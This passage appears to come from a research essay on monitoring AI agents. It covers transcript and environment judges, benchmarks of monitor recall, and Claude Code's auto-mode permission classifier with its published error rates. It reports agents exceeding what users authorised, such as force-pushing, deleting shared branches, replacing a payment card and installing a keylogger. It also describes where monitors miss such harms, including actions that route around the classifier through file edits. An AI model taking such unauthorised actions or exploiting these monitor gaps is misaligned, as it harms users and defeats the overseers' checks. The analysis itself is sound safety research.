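The poem shows that context can be decisive, but not how often it is. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to measure this. They took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and asked two separate groups of paid workers whether each one was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged each comment.

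The verdict differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were judged toxic only with context and four only without it. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since different people judged the comments with and without context, but the rise in toxic comments from 11 to 16 was statistically significant.

The researchers then trained classifiers on a larger set of 20,000 comments, half of them labelled with context. They found no evidence that the classifiers were more accurate when shown the previous comment. One likely reason is that context mattered for so few comments. If context changes 5% of the labels, even a classifier that used it perfectly would gain at most about five percentage points in accuracy. Toxic examples were also scarce, with 59 in one half of the data and 151 in the other.

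When the researchers gave workers all the earlier comments in a discussion, the workers tended to ignore them completely. The researchers had to add a question about the previous comment to get the workers to read the context.

Newer language models seem to make better use of context, at least when it is well chosen. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested models on 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. Adding a two-sentence description of the video raised recall by 12 percentage points on average. This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, since the models, languages and kind of context all differed. A description of the video may also contain more new information than the previous comment does. In the earlier work surveyed in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech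 Detection* (2025), generic context often had little effect or made models worse, but some studies reported gains from selected context, such as article titles or earlier replies.

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 requests that look harmful with two contexts, one meant to make the request safe to answer and one meant to make it unsafe. The contexts are based on contextual integrity, the theory that whether it is proper to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it and the norms of the setting. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Context had a large effect on their judgements, and the effect was very unlikely to be due to chance.

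The design resembles the earlier pair of world states *s* and *s*′ with the same *x*. If the majority always judged one context safe and the other unsafe, a model given only the request would be right half the time. When given the context too, seven models matched the human majority on between 78% and 89% of the combinations, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. Commercial models' judgments differed from people's mainly in the safe contexts, where people saw no problem with answering.

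These figures show how much a true description can help. CASE-Bench uses invented contexts that are stipulated to be true. A real user's account of themselves may be false, so a monitor that accepts it may still not know who the user is.

### Models that read a written policy

If a model can read the policy, it should be able to take a rule about intent and apply only that rule. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this with three separate rules, which cover offensive wording, the writer's harmful intent, and practical instructions for causing harm. A news report that quotes a threat might break the rule on wording but not the rule on intent.

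Existing datasets don't label posts for each rule, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 score every text from 0 to 10 on six features and converted the scores into labels. A text counted as having harmful intention if it was about something harmful, endorsed it, and showed clearly more endorsement than distancing. This label is a stand-in for the most explicit form of intent, because everything needed to assign it is in the text.

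On a sample of 20,000 comments from news sites, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 92% recall against the dataset's own label, which mixes many kinds of harm. Under the rule about intention, its accuracy was 92% but its recall fell to 25%. GPT-5.2 had 91% accuracy and 33% recall. As with the thousand deletions, high accuracy hid the failure because few comments broke the rule. All four models did much better on a dataset from OpenAI, with recall between 80% and 90%, so the weakness doesn't appear on every dataset. Some of the apparent misses may also be mistakes in GPT-4.1's labels. Still, a developer who tested a monitor only on a general "harmful or not" label could miss a serious weakness in how it judges intent.

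When two rules called for different verdicts on the same text, the models often gave the same verdict under both. This was clearest for the rules about intention and instructions. The models seemed to respond to how harmful the text was overall rather than to the question they had been asked.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) looked at whether better definitions would help. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, meaning they use them among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. The researchers tested four general-purpose models and four systems built for moderation, first with a bare description of the task and then with explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

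No system reliably agreed with the community's labels. Systems whose policy wasn't part of the prompt couldn't be steered at all. The definitions changed models' stated reasons more than their decisions, so a developer who read only the explanations might think that a new definition had worked.

Part of the difficulty may be that moderators often don't know whether an author belongs to the group, and no definition of "reclaimed" can supply that information. The community's annotators were first asked to assume that the author did belong. A model that doesn't make the same assumption is answering a different question, so its labels could differ from theirs even if it misread nothing.

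### Missing facts and different values

A developer can show labellers more information when they disagree because they lack a fact, but somebody with the authority to set the rule has to settle disagreements about values.

The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to supply the missing fact and ask again. Suppose ten engineers split five to five on whether deleting a bucket was catastrophic. If nine say yes after learning that no other copy existed, most of the disagreement was about that fact. If they instead learn that the bucket held the sales analysis from the earlier example, which the company could recompute, and still split five to five, they probably disagree about how large a loss has to be to count as catastrophic.

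Researchers usually have to work out why annotators disagreed from the finished labels. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people annotate Reddit comments in the context of their threads, recording what each comment implied and about whom. The annotators then looked for the causes of their disagreements on 47 English comments. All three had agreed on the opening questions about whether each of these comments was toxic. Depending on the question, they had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of them. After they corrected plain errors and set aside cases where different answers were all correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different but reasonable interpretations.

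So raw disagreement can greatly overstate how far people really differ. But the sample was small, and the annotators were judging the causes of their own disagreements.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their label. Some pairs of annotators highlighted the same words but chose different labels, one calling the post hateful and the other merely offensive. According to the study, this suggests that they drew the line in different places, since careless readers would be unlikely to pick out identical words.

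That is a good argument that carelessness didn't cause the disagreement, but a missing fact still could have. Two people can highlight the same slur and disagree because one assumes that the author belongs to the targeted group and the other doesn't. They would share values but have different guesses about *s*. According to the study, cultural differences can't be distinguished from personal ones in its data, because it had only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds.

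People who share the relevant background still sometimes disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which produced the 300 posts that Chance and Chang used, argues that attitudes to reclaimed words vary within communities as well as between them. A single majority label hides this division, and a monitor trained on such labels will treat the minority's view as an error.

It would help if a model could at least recognise contested cases and pass them to a person, but its confidence may be a poor guide to which cases are contested. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that a model can be most confident about the posts on which people disagree most. A platform that escalated only low-confidence posts could then miss satire and reclaimed slurs that human reviewers should see. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) instead measures the similarity between several pieces of a model's reasoning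 about the same post. The study uses disagreement among human annotators to decide which posts deserve review, but notes that such disagreement doesn't directly identify either ambiguity or a conflict of values.

### From posts to agents

An agent's developer can use several of these methods. Written rules with explicit exceptions are easier to test than the single word "catastrophic", especially if the developer tests each rule separately. Observable facts, such as whether the user asked for the deletion, can replace guesses about intent. A reviewer should see the whole sequence of actions where possible, because an agent's work can span many calls, as the poem spanned eight images.

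But moderators have far more examples to learn from. One public dataset contains about two million comments labelled for toxicity, whereas Anthropic had 52 real cases of overstepping to test Claude Code's permission check on. A platform that changes its rule on slurs can find thousands of posts to try it on within a day, while a company that changes its definition of a catastrophic deletion may have no examples to try it on.

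Moderators can also usually correct a mistake. Meta put the second image back and removed the strike, but the user had posted the poem shortly before a march that it urged people to join, and the march was over by the time the image was restored. Some posts also do harm that removing them can't undo, such as revealing where a person in danger lives. For most posts, though, a wrong decision does less harm than the loss of a database, so platforms can tolerate error rates that would be unacceptable for irreversible actions.

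Appeals improve the labels as well as the outcomes. The user in Argentina knew what the poem meant and had a reason to object, and the case ended with a corrected label and a published explanation. An agent can also object to a block, and its user can explain what they wanted. But if a monitor wrongly allows a deletion, as with the auditors' archive, nobody may notice until it is too late to appeal.

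Much of a post's meaning is in its words and pictures, so the reviewers had most of what they needed once they had all eight images. But even an agent's complete transcript may leave out evidence a monitor needs, such as what is inside a storage bucket.

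## Experiments that change what the monitor can see

A monitor can miss a catastrophe because the visible context *x* lacks the necessary information, which is the irreducible error, or because the monitor fails to use information that *x* contains. These failures have different remedies, so the developer needs to find out which one occurred. If the same monitor succeeds when given another fact, *x* was probably missing that fact. If a person or another model succeeds with the same *x*, the information was there and the monitor didn't use it.

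*The Oversight Gap* (2026) uses constructed transcripts to separate missing evidence from failure to use evidence. In one condition, nothing in the transcript depended on the deciding fact. Monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3%, the same as guessing, whether the transcript had 2 turns or 64. In another condition, the researchers supplied the evidence that settled the answer and a rule for using it. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, although the evidence was still there. Their results on short transcripts didn't predict this drop, so a developer has to test each monitor on transcripts as long as those it will be used on.

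### Transcript, environment or both

Setia and colleagues tested how often the evidence of harm lies outside the transcript. They kept the judge model and the definition of harm fixed and changed only what the judge could see. A transcript judge read the record of the agent's actions and its final message. An environment judge got no transcript, but had tools for inspecting the environment without changing it. A combined judge had both the transcript and the tools. All three judged the agent's behaviour after it had finished.

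The agents worked in a file system, a web browser or an ordinary desktop. In the file system and browser, an independent check of the environment established whether harm had occurred. On the desktop, the researchers used existing human labels, and the environment judge inspected saved screens and original files instead of a live machine. The transcript judge and the environment judge both gave verdicts on 127 real harms:

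| Setting | Harms | Both caught it | Environment judge only | Transcript judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Desktop | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The transcript judge caught 60% of the harms and the environment judge 78%. Flagging a run whenever either judge objected would have caught 86%.

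The difference was largest in the browser, probably because a click doesn't show its effect the way a typed command usually does. In one case, an agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The transcript recorded that the agent had saved a card, but not that it had replaced an existing one.

Running two judges can catch more harm than running one even if both see the same thing, because a model's verdicts vary from run to run. Setia and colleagues didn't repeat their runs, so they can't say how much of the gain came from this variation. Chance probably doesn't explain the browser result, where the environment judge caught 16 harms that the transcript judge missed, and the transcript judge caught none that the environment judge missed. On the desktop the corresponding figures were 6 and 8, which is weak evidence for either source.

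The extra coverage also came with more false alarms. Of 86 harmless desktop runs, the transcript judge flagged 6, the environment judge flagged 14, and at least one of them flagged 15. If the desktop rates held for 1,000 runs, 20 of them dangerous, the transcript judge would catch about 13 dangerous runs and raise 68 false alarms. Accepting a flag from either judge would catch about 15 and raise 171. That is roughly 50 extra false alarms for each extra catch, which may be worthwhile if the harm is a lost database rather than a misplaced file.

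Some of those false alarms may have been correct. People had labelled the desktop runs from the transcripts, so they would have labelled a run harmless if its damage was visible only in the environment.

In a small test, the transcript judge missed more harm when the task's wording presented the action as authorised, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The test used one agent model in each setting, and researchers staged the harms. In designing the harms, they also determined where the evidence would appear, so the split between 33 and 10 describes these test sets and not the harms that real agents cause. The test provides much stronger evidence that both groups exist than it does for their relative size.

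### Harms that one source cannot show

The theory predicts several of the misses. In one file-system case, an agent set up a keylogger, a program that records what somebody types, but it hadn't taken effect when the environment judge checked. A judge that sees only the environment at a single moment can't settle such a case. Checking later would help an investigator, but a monitor that has to decide before the action executes would still have to predict its effects.

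In another case, an agent deleted some documents, and the environment judge couldn't distinguish the emptied folder from one that had never held any files. The two histories have the same *x*, but a list of the files made beforehand would have separated them. A blocking monitor has an advantage here because it can check before the deletion. Listing the contents of the thousand buckets would reveal the live data, though it might not show whether another copy existed.

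In eight of the ten harmful runs that only the transcript judge caught, a desktop agent went along with a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. The outcomes were harmless, but human labelers counted the runs as harmful because of what the agent had decided to do. An environment judge mostly sees outcomes and a transcript judge mostly sees decisions, so which one performs better depends partly on whether "harm" means a harmful outcome or a harmful decision.

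The combined judge caught both the keylogger and the deleted documents, which the other two judges had missed. A rule that flags a run when either judge objects can't catch a harm that becomes clear only when the two sources are read together. The auditor who checked one fact about each bucket had the same problem. But these are only two cases, and the transcript judge could see the deletion command, so it may simply have misjudged that command.

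### Why the combined judge looked less

On the 150 desktop runs, the combined judge averaged 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the environment judge. An average of 7.4 and 18.5 of those calls, respectively, gathered evidence. Both judges used the same model and had the same budget, so the combined judge could have gathered more evidence.

Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge given a transcript stops inspecting the environment. This is partly sensible, because a transcript contains information that the environment judge has to find by investigating. But a transcript can also make a judge confident about things it should check. In one browser case, the combined judge missed a harm that the environment judge found.

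When a judge has tools, its visible context depends partly on what it chooses to look up. A fact it could have looked up but didn't is still missing from *x* when it gives its verdict.

It is less clear that looking less made the verdicts worse. The paper's abstract states that the combined judge missed more harms than the environment judge, but the detailed results show this only in the browser, where the combined judge missed two and the environment judge missed one. Across all three settings, the combined judge caught 81% of the harms on which it gave a verdict (102 of 126), compared with 78% for the environment judge. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on half of the desktop runs, the combined judge again made far fewer calls but had higher recall than the environment judge, at 77% compared with 60%.

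The case for two separate judges therefore rests on the 109 harms they caught between them, only seven more than the combined judge's 102. Two judges also cost about 1.7 times as much per run. A developer could instead have one judge inspect the environment before reading the transcript, which might keep the search thorough without the cost of a second judge. Setia and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

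### Using disagreement to decide when to abstain

Another advantage of separate judges is that their disagreements mark doubtful cases. On the desktop, the two judges agreed on 123 of 147 runs, or 84%. The error rate was 15% on those runs, compared with 20% on all runs when a run was counted as harmful if either judge objected.

The remaining 24 runs were hard to call: 14 were harmful and 10 were harmless. Flagging them all would be wrong 42% of the time, so it makes sense to send them to a person. But 14 of the 19 errors among the agreed verdicts were harms that both judges missed. Reviewing only the runs where the judges disagree would not catch these errors, which would be the most worrying ones in real use.

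The environment judge also gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser runs because it hadn't found the evidence it needed. All 26 were harmless, so about half of the harmless browser runs would have needed another check.

### A few steps or the whole transcript

Inspecting the environment adds facts from outside the transcript, but it takes less work to show the monitor more of the transcript itself. *StepShield* (2026) varied how many earlier steps a model saw when it judged an agent's current step, and scored how often it caught rogue behaviour early. The score was 0.52 with the current step alone, 0.59 with the previous five steps added, and 0.55 with the whole history. Showing the whole history also raised the time per judgement from 510 to 850 milliseconds.

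The rise from 0.52 to 0.59 suggests that the current step alone lacked useful information. Missing information can't explain the fall to 0.55, because the whole history includes the five steps. According to *StepShield*, irrelevant early steps dilute the evidence. The differences are small, and the best window probably depends on the task. If an agent listed a bucket's contents 40 steps before deleting it, a five-step window would leave out the information needed to judge the deletion.

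He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, compared monitors on agents that gradually stop doing the task the user gave them. They built 248 transcripts from desktop, financial and clinical tasks: 80 harmless runs, 81 in which the agent drifted from its task, and 87 with a subtler fault they call pseudo-consistency. In one such run, the agent set the computer's volume to maximum as asked and then carried on with plausible but unnecessary checks.

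Each monitor's score is its F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged runs that are faulty. A perfect monitor scores 100.

| Monitor | What it saw | F1 on drift | F1 on pseudo-consistency | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety judge | One step | 28.6 | 1.2 | 0.9% |
| General safety judge | Three steps | 32.3 | 0.0 | 0.4% |
| A second general safety judge | Whole transcript | 29.5 | 0.7 | 0.4% |
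| Strict policy guard | One step and up to six before it | 66.0 | 67.9 | 96.6% |
| He and colleagues' monitor | The task and every step so far | 86.2 | 34.3 | 0.9% |

The general judges did about equally badly regardless of how much they saw. The strict guard got respectable F1 scores by flagging nearly everything.

The monitor from He and colleagues first lists what the task requires and what evidence would show that each requirement has been met. At each step, a language model fills in a form about how the agent's action relates to that list. Fixed formulas then turn the form into three scores, which measure how far the agent has strayed from its permitted role, its goal and its evidence. Small deviations add up until they trigger an alarm.

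When the researchers paired a harmless transcript with a different task's description, the monitor's score almost always rose, so the monitor was responding to the relation between the task and the actions, as the researchers intended. They describe the general judges' problem as "a representation failure, not only a context-length failure".

The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the monitors differed in their instructions, methods and rules for raising an alarm. The general judges were looking for unsafe behaviour, and a few unnecessary checks may not be unsafe. The transcripts averaged only 7.9 steps, so a three-step window covered a large part of many runs. The experiment gives good evidence that a monitor needs to look for the right behaviour, but little evidence about very long transcripts.

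The pseudo-consistency results also suggest that the monitor lacked information. With GPT-4o filling in the form, the monitor caught 30 of 31 pseudo-consistent desktop runs but only 1 of 26 financial ones and 1 of 30 clinical ones. A desktop usually shows when a task is complete, so unnecessary work after that point is easy to notice. In the financial and clinical tasks, the agent mostly read and compared documents, and nothing in the environment showed when it had checked enough. He and colleagues argue that no monitor with the same view could reliably tell necessary checks from unnecessary ones. They may be right, but they didn't test human experts, who might recognise pointless checks that the model accepted.

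### Missing evidence that is in plain sight

*ATBench* and *HINTBench* are better suited to measuring information that the monitor sees but doesn't use, because they give the monitor the whole transcript and compare its answers with those of people who read the same transcript.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 transcripts averaging about nine turns, 497 of them unsafe. In some, a danger introduced early takes effect several turns later. In one unsafe run, a user asks an agent to pay a supplier called Acme Vendor Solutions. A tool returns account details that name the holder as Global Payouts Inc, and the agent pays anyway. A monitor can notice the mismatch from the transcript alone.

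The best model tested, GPT-5.4, caught 87% of the unsafe runs, but its other scores imply that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. It correctly identified the source of the danger, from eight categories, in 34% of unsafe runs, and how the agent had failed, from 14 categories, in only 13.5%. Three graduate students who labelled a sample of 50 unsafe transcripts matched the official answers 85% of the time on the source of the danger and 67% on the type of failure. The lower human score on failure type shows that some of those categories are ambiguous, but ambiguity can't account for most of the model's errors there.

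Training results support the same conclusion. After a small model was trained on 2,000 similar transcripts, its accuracy in naming the source of danger rose from 6.6% to 32.2%, although it saw no more of each test case. GPT-5.4 was right on 96% of the cases built to have long contexts and delayed dangers, compared with 74% overall, so length wasn't its main obstacle. Some smaller models were right on 10% or fewer of those long cases.

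*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has no attacker. In its 596 transcripts, which average 24 steps, the user means well and the tools work as described, but the agent may still do something dangerous, such as transferring money without confirming the recipient. When classifying whole transcripts as safe or unsafe, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average F1 of 80 over the two classes, against 91 for people. Models did much worse when they had to find the risky steps and name the exact type of failure. The best model scored below 38 on this task, against 73 for people.

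More reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 for detection without extended reasoning and 75 with the largest reasoning budget.

The researchers also cut each unsafe transcript off just after its first risky action, which is close to what a blocking monitor sees. The best average F1 fell to 64. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about 88% of unsafe runs from whole transcripts but only about 40% from the shortened ones. With the shortened transcripts, it also flagged only about 6% of safe cases, down from 24%, so part of the change came from the model flagging less often overall.

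The shortened transcripts left out the consequences, but they may still have contained the deciding information. Each one included the risky action and everything that led up to it, which is enough to recognise many of these failures. For example, a monitor can see that an agent has skipped a confirmation before the money reaches the wrong account. Whole transcripts also gave the model more chances to catch a risky step, because a risky run contained more than two on average. Giving people the shortened transcripts would be the most direct way to separate these explanations, but the paper reports human results only for whole ones.

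Both benchmarks consist mostly of transcripts that language models wrote, including the results of the tool calls. *HINTBench*'s synthetic cases came from 30 starting scenarios, and only 60 of its transcripts reconstruct patterns from real office agents. A transcript written to illustrate a danger usually contains the evidence for it because its writer included it. Such benchmarks can measure how well a monitor uses evidence, but not how often real transcripts lack it.

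### Reading the monitor's internal states

A language model can contain information that doesn't appear in its answer. As the model processes a transcript, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and researchers can train a simple classifier on those numbers.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, used this method to look for unused information in guard models. They took pairs of transcripts with identical messages and the same final action. The transcripts in each pair differed only in the specification of the tool that the agent called. One specification lacked some information, which made the call unsafe. The deciding difference was therefore in the visible context.

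Given pairs of safe and unsafe transcripts, three guard models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe one the higher danger score. Jiao and Anderson then ranked the pairs using the difference between the models' average internal states for safe and unsafe transcripts. This method ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly using the guards' internal states, and up to 98% using those of general-purpose models. When they made the same edit to the specification of a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to about chance, so the method wasn't just detecting the edit.

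They then trained classifiers on the internal states of general-purpose models and tested them on six sets of agent transcripts. The average F1 over safe and unsafe classes was 80.7 for a simple classifier and 86.2 for a more elaborate one, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard. The method takes only about 40 milliseconds per transcript because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

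Much of that gain probably came from training on similar data. The classifiers had learned from other transcripts in the same six sets, while the existing guards were tested without further training. When the researchers trained a whole model on the same data and had it answer normally, it did about as well as the more elaborate classifier. On sets that the classifiers hadn't trained on, the best classifier's lead shrank to 4.6 points (65.7 against 61.1). Using internal states takes little compute and recovers unused information, but unfamiliar cases remain a problem.

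Reading the monitor's own internal states can't recover a missing fact, because the monitor computes them from *x*. If two world states produce the same *x*, they also produce the same internal states, so the irreducible error doesn't change. A monitor that read the agent's internal states would have new evidence, which might reveal what the agent expected to happen or was trying to do. This would help most with judgements of intent. But if the agent had deleted a bucket without looking inside, its internal states wouldn't reveal what the bucket had contained.

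## A monitor in daily use: Claude Code's permission check

Claude Code's permission check, called auto mode, is a blocking monitor in everyday use, and Anthropic has published error rates for it. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and people who see many of them stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, makes these decisions instead. Anthropic described the system in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the default in current versions of Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

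### What the classifier receives

Many actions never reach the classifier. Fixed rules let the agent read and search files. They also let it edit files inside the user's project, because the user can review those edits through version control (software that stores earlier versions of the code). The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project.

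The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages because they could contain a persuasive but wrong argument, such as a claim that the user has already approved a deletion. It removes the results of tool calls because they may contain text written by an attacker, which is also why Google's browser monitor gets no web content. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the results. For example, if an agent sends passwords to an outside website, the action goes against what the user wanted, whatever the agent read beforehand. But if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine without the results whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

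The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers with a single token, yes or no. Actions it doesn't flag go ahead. When it flags one, it gets the same context again and reasons about it before deciding. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

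### The category it looks for

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the classifier's target as actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". Anthropic doesn't ask it to judge whether an action is catastrophic. More than 20 default rules cover specific cases, such as mass deletion of cloud storage and switching off logs. The classifier checks an action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. By default, it trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the servers already linked to that project's code, but a company can add its own storage buckets and domains.

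These are proxy concepts. They are much easier to apply than "catastrophic" because the transcript contains more of the evidence, but they give different answers. If an agent chose the 1,000 buckets itself, the rule against mass deletion should lead the classifier to block every command, including the 980 harmless ones. If the user listed all 1,000 by name, the classifier would probably allow every command, including the 20 that destroy the only copy of live data.

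### The error rates and what rarity does to them

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The "overeager" actions came from real sessions in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
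| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. It receives no new facts, so it trades one kind of error for the other.

The 17% is the most important figure and also the least certain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52. If the true rate were below about 8%, nine or more misses would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above about 30%, nine or fewer would be equally unlikely. So the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so the published rates may be averages over several runs.)

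That interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be better or worse at catching those.

The false-positive rate looks tiny, but its practical meaning depends on how rare danger is. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is dangerous. A million calls then include 100 dangerous ones, and at the March rates the results would be:

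| | Dangerous calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 of 100 | about 85,000 | about 910 |
| Both stages | 83 of 100 | about 4,000 | about 48 |

Only about 2% of the blocks would be correct. The second stage loses about ten catches but avoids 81,000 false alarms. Because the miss rate is uncertain, the number of catches could be from 70 to 92.

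In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to only one retry, because the agent reads the reason and finds another route. Forty-eight false alarms per catch would be intolerable if each one stopped the work. OpenAI's comparable check for its Codex agent judges only actions that need to go outside a restricted environment. On internal traffic, OpenAI found that the check approved 99.1% of those actions and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead, which implies that only about 8% of actions needed a verdict.

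The rarity of dangerous calls also makes customer reports harder to interpret. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto have included a denial since mid-May, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective. It may be, but at the March error rates, most blocks would be mistakes if fewer than about one call in 200 were dangerous.

### Permission and its scope

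In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged the user's permission, meaning what the user had told the agent it could do. The scope of a permission is which operations it covers, on which files or systems, and with how large an effect. An action can serve the user's goal and still be outside that scope.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, stored on the user's computer, a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by matching a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user had clearly permitted some cleanup, but hadn't said whether it included the server, where colleagues might still need the branches.

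Two users could type those words and mean different things. If the label is what the user privately meant, no classifier could be right about both. Anthropic avoids much of this problem by using a different label. It instructs the classifier to count as authorised only what the user's words establish, and to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, the classifier should block the deletion for both users, and the user who did mean the server has to confirm it.

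The misses happened despite this rule. When a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to shared code), the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the stored history of the code. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. The text it needed to judge these cases correctly was in its context, so the misses were mostly failures to use evidence. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

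Permission also has to come from the user. When Claude Code delegates part of a job to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it would appear authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task at delegation, while it can still see the user's own words.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for maintaining software systems that made the goal clear but left the targets, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones (confidence interval 74% to 87%).

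Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never sees. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it judged. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, which is about as good as blocking three in ten at random.

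Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the 17%, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose. The earlier theory also predicts nearly equal blocking rates when the visible context contains no information about the label. Someone who wrote down the intended scope in advance can label such an action, but a classifier that reads only the request may have no way to infer the label.

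In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard, under which an agent has permission only for what its task needs. They tested auto mode on thousands of calls across 97 office, banking and travel tasks, including some calls that the tasks needed and many that they didn't. In one task, the user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. The agent needs to change the payment to the new rent, but it doesn't need to check the account balance, even though doing so harms nobody.

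Auto mode allowed 54% of the unnecessary calls. When the researchers gave harmful calls more weight, the figure fell to 30%, so it was stricter about more harmful calls. But the four other systems they tested allowed only about 8% to 13% on the weighted measure. Auto mode's advantage was that it refused fewer legitimate calls: in three runs it refused between four and eight of the 316 calls that the tasks permitted, while the others refused between 17 and 127. Anthropic didn't set out to block unnecessary balance checks, so the 54% is weak evidence about safety. The weighted figure is more worrying because it mostly reflects transfers and other irreversible actions.

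In another test, the user's own message contained the instruction to make each call, and auto mode allowed every call. This is strong evidence that its verdicts depend on what the user asked for. It also means the classifier offers little protection to a user who asks for the wrong thing.

### Testing other contexts

Anthropic tested the classifier on its overeager cases with several versions of the visible context. Performance fell when the context included the agent's messages and the tool results. Extra information can't make the best possible rule worse, so the problem was how the classifier used it. Anthropic suspects that the classifier works better with a short transcript and is less swayed when the transcript leaves out the agent's account of events.

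A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, so a developer who measured only recall would have chosen it. But it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for, because without the user's messages it had no evidence of permission. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and with 52 cases a modest difference could easily be due to chance.

### People as the alternative

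In August 2026, Anthropic reported a direct comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

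The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, out of 116. A second check by a person who approves requests out of habit would therefore have added almost nothing. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The comparison probably favours auto mode. The commands were clearly dangerous and had replaced the agent's real proposals, so there was little doubt about scope, which is where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The result also gives recall but no false-positive rate. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these differences to explain easily, and a monitor should be compared with how carefully people actually check commands.

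Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and people who approve actions by hand may work on riskier systems. The safety systems may also flag the two kinds of session at different rates.

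Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests by the August figures, but they reject 39% of its plans. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but the higher rejection rate suggests that people read more closely when there is less to read. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Adding facts about the environment

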